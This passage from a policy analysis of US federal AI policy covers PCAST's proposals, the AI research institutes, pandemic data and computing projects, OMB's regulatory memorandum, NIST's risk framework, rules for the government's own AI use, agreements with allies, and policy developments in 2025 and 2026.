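The council's proposals on talent were less developed. It wanted the United States to attract and keep the world's best AI researchers, but Schwarber noted that it suggested no specific steps to attract foreign students and scholars. At home, PCAST recommended NSF graduate fellowships for every computer science undergraduate with grades above a set level. It also proposed 50 local retraining boards, with grants of up to $1 million each, and hoped that by 2025 they would bring "millions of Americans" into technical jobs. The grants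 would total at most $50 million, or $25 a person for two million people. That could pay to set up the boards, but the training would need other funding.

### An AI institute in every state

NSF had already started a program of National AI Research Institutes, each a group of universities and other partners working on one theme. PCAST recommended at least one institute in every state, linked in consortia that would share data and computers, and put the cost at $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is enough to give 50 institutes $20 million each, the size of the first awards.

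PCAST counted six institutes in its report because NSF planned six at the time. In August 2020 the government announced seven, according to AIwire's *Trump Administration Announces $1B in AI and Quantum Research Institutes Nationwide* (2020). The seven AI institutes, at $20 million each, accounted for only $140 million of the billion dollars in the headline, which also covered five quantum research centers at the Energy Department.

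NSF and its partners added eleven institutes in 2021, seven in 2023 and two in 2024. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a coordinating hub. Three of the five were renewals, so the total since 2020 is 29. Many institutes have partners in several states, which widens the program's reach, but the program is still well short of one institute per state.

Funding for the NSF-led institutes has stayed below the $200 million a year that PCAST's plan implied. Agencies spent $77.9 million on them in fiscal 2022 and $118.5 million in fiscal 2023. Congress appropriated $69 million for fiscal 2024, and Biden requested $72.3 million for fiscal 2025. Most of the drop in 2024 came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. NSF's share fell from $64.4 million to $52.3 million.

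### Papers and supercomputers for the pandemic

In March 2020 OSTP helped set up two projects that gave researchers data and computing power within weeks. Droegemeier and science advisers from other countries had asked publishers to make coronavirus research freely available. On March 16 the White House announced the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset, or CORD-19, a collection of papers that software could read. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, built it with partners that included Microsoft, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a Georgetown University research center and the National Library of Medicine. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, posted questions from medical experts, and the White House called on AI researchers to write tools to find answers in the papers.

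CORD-19 began with about 29,000 papers and had more than a million when the Allen Institute stopped updating it in June 2022. It has clearly been useful for research on search engines. In NIST's TREC-COVID contest, teams searched the collection and people with biomedical training judged whether the results were relevant. The contest tested how well the systems found papers, but could not show whether doctors treated patients any better as a result.

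The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, announced on March 22, let scientists apply for free time on some of the world's largest computers. The Energy Department's national laboratories, NASA and NSF-funded centers supplied machines, as did universities and companies including IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IBM helped organize the consortium, and Gil was one of its leaders. The consortium grew from about 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) to about 600, with 43 members and more than 100 projects.

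Vought and Droegemeier praised the consortium's "successes" in August 2020, less than five months after it started. It had shown that rival companies and agencies could share computers quickly. There is less evidence that it produced medical benefits. As an example of what supercomputers contributed during the pandemic, NITRD cited a study that used AI to simulate the movements of the virus's spike protein. This helps explain how the virus works but is several steps away from a treatment. By late 2021 officials were working on a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing group of experts and computer owners who could share computers quickly in another emergency.

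Both projects addressed a single emergency, but most AI researchers needed computers for other work. In January 2024, NSF opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a more general service.

### Industries of the Future Institutes and the Genesis Mission

The Industries of the Future Institutes were PCAST's version of Droegemeier's Alpha Institutes. Each would employ several hundred to a few thousand researchers from government, industry and universities, and work on at least two of the five fields. PCAST proposed that the Energy Department choose them by competition, beginning with one applying AI to manufacturing and one applying it to biotechnology. The council's model was Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, which had taken ideas from basic science to products. PCAST thought no single company could now carry the risk of such work.

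PCAST's December presentation, *Industries of the Future Institutes* (2020), set out a design for the institutes. Several federal agencies would provide the first money, but most of the funding would eventually come from other participants. Each institute would probably be a limited liability company with a small management team, a board with balanced representation from all sectors, and a simple master agreement on intellectual property. A national office would connect the institutes.

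The hardest problem, still unresolved, was persuading companies to pay for most of an institute that they did not control and to share its discoveries with competitors. PCAST listed flexible terms that might persuade them, but it listed no company commitments and no federal budget. It planned to ask researchers for comments and hold listening sessions next. Its final report, *Industries of the future institutes* (2021), came out as the administration was ending, and no later administration appears to have created an institute on this model.

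Trump revived some of the research ideas on November 24, 2025, when he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific data sets, AI models and automated laboratories, and to apply it to at least 20 national challenges in fields such as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology and quantum information science. Gil, now the department's under secretary for science, leads the work there, and Kratsios coordinates the other agencies.

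The closest match to the Genesis platform in the 2020 report is a proposal called the Accelerated Discovery Workflow. AI would search existing knowledge, computers would simulate promising possibilities, and AI models would then suggest new candidates and guide experiments. Genesis combines the tools for each of these steps. Gil had a part in both, so a direct influence is plausible, although many scientists were pursuing the same approach by 2025.

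The two plans differ most in who is in charge. PCAST wanted new institutes in which companies and universities would be equal partners with the government, while the Genesis Mission is a federal program that companies can join through agreements with the Energy Department. The mission doesn't need a new kind of institution, since the department already owns the laboratories and many of the computers. Its funding still depends on the yearly budget cycle, because Trump made the Genesis order, like the one in 2019, subject to the availability of appropriations.

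## How did the initiative deal with the risks of AI and with rules for it?

The initiative dealt with AI's risks mostly through guidance that companies did not have to follow. OMB told regulators to consider alternatives before writing new rules for private AI, NIST promoted voluntary technical standards, and the agreements with allies were not legally binding. Trump set firmer requirements for the government's own use of AI in December 2020, and agencies still publish the lists of AI uses that his order introduced.

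### The memorandum on private uses of AI

OMB's long-delayed memorandum, known as M-21-06, covers AI that companies and others outside the federal government develop and use. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He gave them ten principles to consider:

1. public trust: promote reliable, robust and trustworthy AI;
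2. public participation: let the public comment at every stage of rulemaking;
3. scientific integrity: base decisions on good evidence and show a clear need for any rule;
4. risk assessment: decide which risks are acceptable, since removing every risk is unnecessary;
5. benefits and costs: compare AI with the system it would replace;
6. flexibility: set performance goals and avoid prescribing technical designs;
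7. fairness: consider whether AI increases or reduces unlawful discrimination;
8. disclosure: consider when people need to know that AI is in use and how it works;
9. safety and security: protect systems and their data from failure and attack;
10. coordination: work with other agencies so that policies are consistent.

Before regulating, an agency had to identify a specific problem, such as a market failure or a threat to privacy, and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private action, already dealt with it. It also had to consider alternatives to a rule, including guidance, pilot programs with exemptions from current rules, and industry standards. If it still wanted to regulate, it had to estimate the benefits and costs of each option, in dollars where possible. Riskier uses of AI could justify stricter rules.

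In a technical appendix, Vought acknowledged that an AI system pursuing its defined goals may diverge from what people originally intended. AI safety researchers call this misalignment. Vought thought existing approaches to risk remained relevant because delegating decisions to people carries some of the same dangers. For higher-risk systems, he told agencies to consider backups and ways to detect errors and control a system's capabilities when it fails.

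### Applying the tests to a medical product

The memorandum guides agencies in writing rules and does not decide whether a particular product may be sold. Suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a rule for software that helps doctors find lung cancer on scans. The manufacturer regularly updates the software with new data, and an update could make it less accurate. The figures below are invented.

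The FDA would first compare the software with doctors working alone. In 10,000 scans that include 100 cancers, doctors alone miss 20, while doctors using the software miss 12 but raise 400 more false alarms. Vought told agencies to consider the type of error as well as the number, and the software changes both. The FDA would also check whether the software is less accurate for some groups of patients, and whether unaided doctors have the same weakness.

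Next, the FDA would compare ways to deal with faulty updates. Suppose one update in ten is faulty and would cause doctors to miss five cancers. Testing each update before release costs $50,000 and catches every fault. This prevents an average of 0.5 missed cancers per update, at a cost of $100,000 per missed cancer prevented. Monitoring each update after release costs $10,000 and catches a fault after two missed cancers. This prevents an average of 0.3 missed cancers per update, at a cost of about $33,000 per missed cancer prevented.

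Monitoring costs less per missed cancer prevented, but testing prevents more of them. Testing costs an extra $40,000 and prevents another 0.2 missed cancers, which works out to $200,000 for each additional one. The FDA should prefer testing if it values preventing a missed cancer at more than $200,000. Under the flexibility principle, a testing rule would set the accuracy that an update must reach and leave the software's design to the manufacturer.

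The answer depends heavily on how often updates fail, and an agency may not know this rate when a technology is new. The memorandum also applied only "to the extent permitted by law", so the FDA could not use it to set aside the safety requirements in medical device law.

### From draft to final version

OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) opened the draft memorandum to public comment in January 2020. The table shows the main differences between that draft and the final version.

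| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | Explicitly excluded | Exclusion deleted, but the focus is still on "narrow" AI |
| Public comment | Agencies "should" provide ample opportunity | Agencies "must" provide it |
| AI that reduces overall risk | Agencies compare AI with what it replaces | Rules should presumably permit it |
| Requirements for companies | No specific warning | Avoid mandates that would harm innovation |
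| Disclosure | May include saying when AI is in use | Adds explanations for experts and non-experts |
| Training data | Must be good enough for its intended use | Sentence deleted |
| Voluntary frameworks | Not a separate alternative to rules | Added, including frameworks for managing risk |

The draft memorandum excluded general AI, which Vought described as "more theoretical". His definition covered systems that might be conscious, match or exceed people across many kinds of task, or improve their own general abilities. The final memorandum dropped the exclusion, but this made little practical difference because it still focused on systems built for particular tasks.

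Other changes made the final version stronger on public participation and transparency, but also gave companies more arguments against a new rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020), a law firm's analysis, found the final guidance consistent with the draft and described the approach as "light-touch".

### Did the memorandum discourage protection?

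*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, objected that the ten principles worked as a checklist agencies had to complete before they could regulate. It argued that some areas already needed tougher rules or enforcement, including medical devices, hiring software and autonomous vehicles. It also warned that OMB's small regulatory review office might lack the AI expertise to judge new rules and could add to agencies' work.

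The main defense of the memorandum is that it left decisions with the agencies that knew each industry. For example, the FDA would still oversee medical devices, and the Transportation Department would still oversee cars. Brookings itself praised this approach and the idea of stronger protection where risks are higher. Vought also wrote that narrowly tailored, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete.

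The reply rebuts the charge that the memorandum prevented regulation, but the guidance still discouraged new rules. Agencies had to justify regulating but could decide to do nothing with much less work. They also had to submit plans to OMB listing regulatory barriers to AI, but the template had no section for harms that existing rules failed to prevent.

There is little evidence of how much the OMB memorandum mattered in practice. The Biden administration took office two months after OMB issued it, and few agencies ever published plans for following it. Brookings pointed to a housing rule that it said made discrimination by algorithms impossible to prove, but that rule was a separate decision.

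### From technical standards to a risk framework

Regulators and companies both needed ways to measure whether AI worked safely. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the standards plan required by the 2019 order, found that the ability to measure this was limited. It identified nine areas for AI standards: terminology, data, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. NIST used "trustworthy AI" to mean systems with qualities such as accuracy, reliability, security, explainability and safety.

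NIST recommended that the government:

- coordinate agencies' work on standards and train more staff to take part in it;
- fund research on how to measure trustworthiness and manage risk;
- work with companies on tests, data sets and standards;
- promote American priorities in international standards work.

In the United States, private organizations develop most technical standards by consensus, and agencies contribute expertise and may use the results in rules or purchasing. Agencies could choose whether to monitor, participate in, influence or lead a particular standards project. NIST warned that a standard written too early could lock in immature technology, while one written too late might not replace what companies already used. It also doubted that standards on ethical issues had enough scientific basis yet.

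In June 2020, PCAST called for a "maturity model" of trustworthy AI in its recommendation 1.6. A maturity model usually describes a series of levels that an organization can use to judge how developed its practices are and what it should improve next.

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI risks), map (identify the risks in context), measure (assess them) and manage (decide how to respond).

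NIST wrote the framework because the National AI Initiative Act required it to. The 2019 plan helped prepare for the framework by calling for research on managing AI risks and listing many of the qualities that the framework covers. A congressional committee later asked the Commerce Department to report on its progress in carrying out the plan's recommendations, as NIST noted in its reply. PCAST's influence is harder to see, because the framework does not rank organizations by levels of maturity.

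### Rules for the government's own AI

M-21-06 excluded the government's own use of AI. Trump addressed that separately on December 3 in *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which required agencies' AI to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The benefits of using AI had to "significantly outweigh the risks", a more demanding test than the one OMB had given regulators of private AI two weeks earlier. Agencies also had to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that did not perform as intended.

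The order required agencies to inventory their uses of AI. A council of agencies' chief information officers had 60 days to explain how. Each agency then had 180 days to complete its first inventory, and had to update it every year. If a system did not comply with the order, the agency had another 120 days to plan how to fix or retire it. Agencies also had to publish their inventories as far as was legal and practical.

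The order had broad exemptions. It did not apply to the Defense Department, intelligence agencies or national security systems, although some of these had their own AI principles. It also exempted AI research and AI built into common commercial products, such as word processors. Inventories left out classified and sensitive uses. The order gave nobody a right to sue.

Early compliance was poor. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that 15 of the 23 civilian agencies it had reviewed correct or complete their inventories.

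The order has nevertheless lasted. Congress made the inventories a legal requirement and, according to the U.S. Code, told OMB to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on government AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still cites the order as one basis for the inventories. It also narrows the exemption for commercial products by requiring agencies to report common uses such as drafting documents and generating code, though they may report these collectively.

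In April 2026, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the latest total of disclosed government AI uses at about 3,600. Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency included research projects it had previously left out.

About 12 percent of the reported uses are "high-impact", a category the second Trump administration introduced. Agencies must manage the risks of these uses or stop them, unless they grant a waiver. They must also report whether they have tested each deployed system, assessed its effects and given people a way to appeal. A use generally counts as high-impact only if AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. For instance, an agency could use AI to inform a decision about someone's benefits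 and argue that an official's judgment was the principal basis.

### Agreements with allies

The administration's first major international agreement on AI was the OECD's set of principles, adopted on May 22, 2019. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed them, according to the OECD (2019). The five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Another five recommendations ask governments to support research, training and international cooperation, among other things.

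The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment that countries are expected to do their best to follow, but it is not legally binding. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD revised the text in 2024 to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

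The administration at first stayed out of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed in 2018. It was the only G7 government to do so, arguing that the group's focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. The United States joined in May 2020, at a meeting of G7 science and technology ministers that Droegemeier and Kratsios led, according to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*.

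Kratsios gave two reasons for the change. He wanted democracies to offer an alternative to China's use of AI for surveillance, and the other members had agreed to change the partnership's scope. He said the Americans had pressed for a clear understanding that the group would not set standards or make policy, according to Press Trust of India's *US Joins G7 Artificial Intelligence Group to Counter China*. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) noted that the group's recommendations were not legally binding and that it had no power over companies.

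A month later, PCAST's recommendation 1.4 also dealt with cooperation with allies, but it was advice, so nobody had to act on it. In September 2020 the United States and Britain signed a declaration on AI research, saying they intended to coordinate priorities and hold regular talks. It provided no money and created no legal duties.

### Droegemeier's case for a seat at the table

Droegemeier has argued that a country needs technological leadership to influence the ethics of AI. In December 2025, he said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *What's the state of the research landscape?* that a leading country is "at the table, driving the conversation" on policies such as the ethical use of AI. He asked whether the United States would lose its place there if it lost its lead. In his interview with Issues in Science and Technology, he made a similar argument, using the OECD principles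 as his example. He thought 34 nations had signed them, but 42 had.

The OECD case supports only part of the argument. Peru and Costa Rica signed the same document without being leaders in AI, so countries did not need technological strength to take part. Europe's influence came partly from regulation. In National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), an OECD official said the United States took part because it feared Europe was becoming the global rule-setter after its 2018 data protection law. Another official, Anne Carblanc, said the Americans made compromises throughout the negotiations.

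The Global Partnership is better evidence for Droegemeier's view. The other members wanted the United States to join, and they changed the group's scope before it did. The United States probably owed some of its bargaining power to its technological leadership and some to the size of its economy. But it used that power to limit what the group could do, so a strong bargaining position does not necessarily produce stronger ethical standards.

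No public statement by Droegemeier on catastrophic risk from AI, or on people losing control of it, has turned up.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration kept the earlier preference for light regulation and voluntary standards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it called for removing rules that slow AI development. It kept NIST's risk framework but told the agency to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It also gave more attention to the most capable models, with government evaluations of their national security risks and research on how to understand and control them.

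Federal policy toward state AI laws became much more forceful. In 2020, Vought had suggested that agencies could use their existing powers against burdensome state laws where AI needed a national market. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold certain federal broadband funds from some states.

An order in June 2026 made a larger change by calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The 2020 memorandum had asked regulators to consider particular uses of AI, but the new order focused on the models themselves.

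The June order stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the government was now licensing models in practice.
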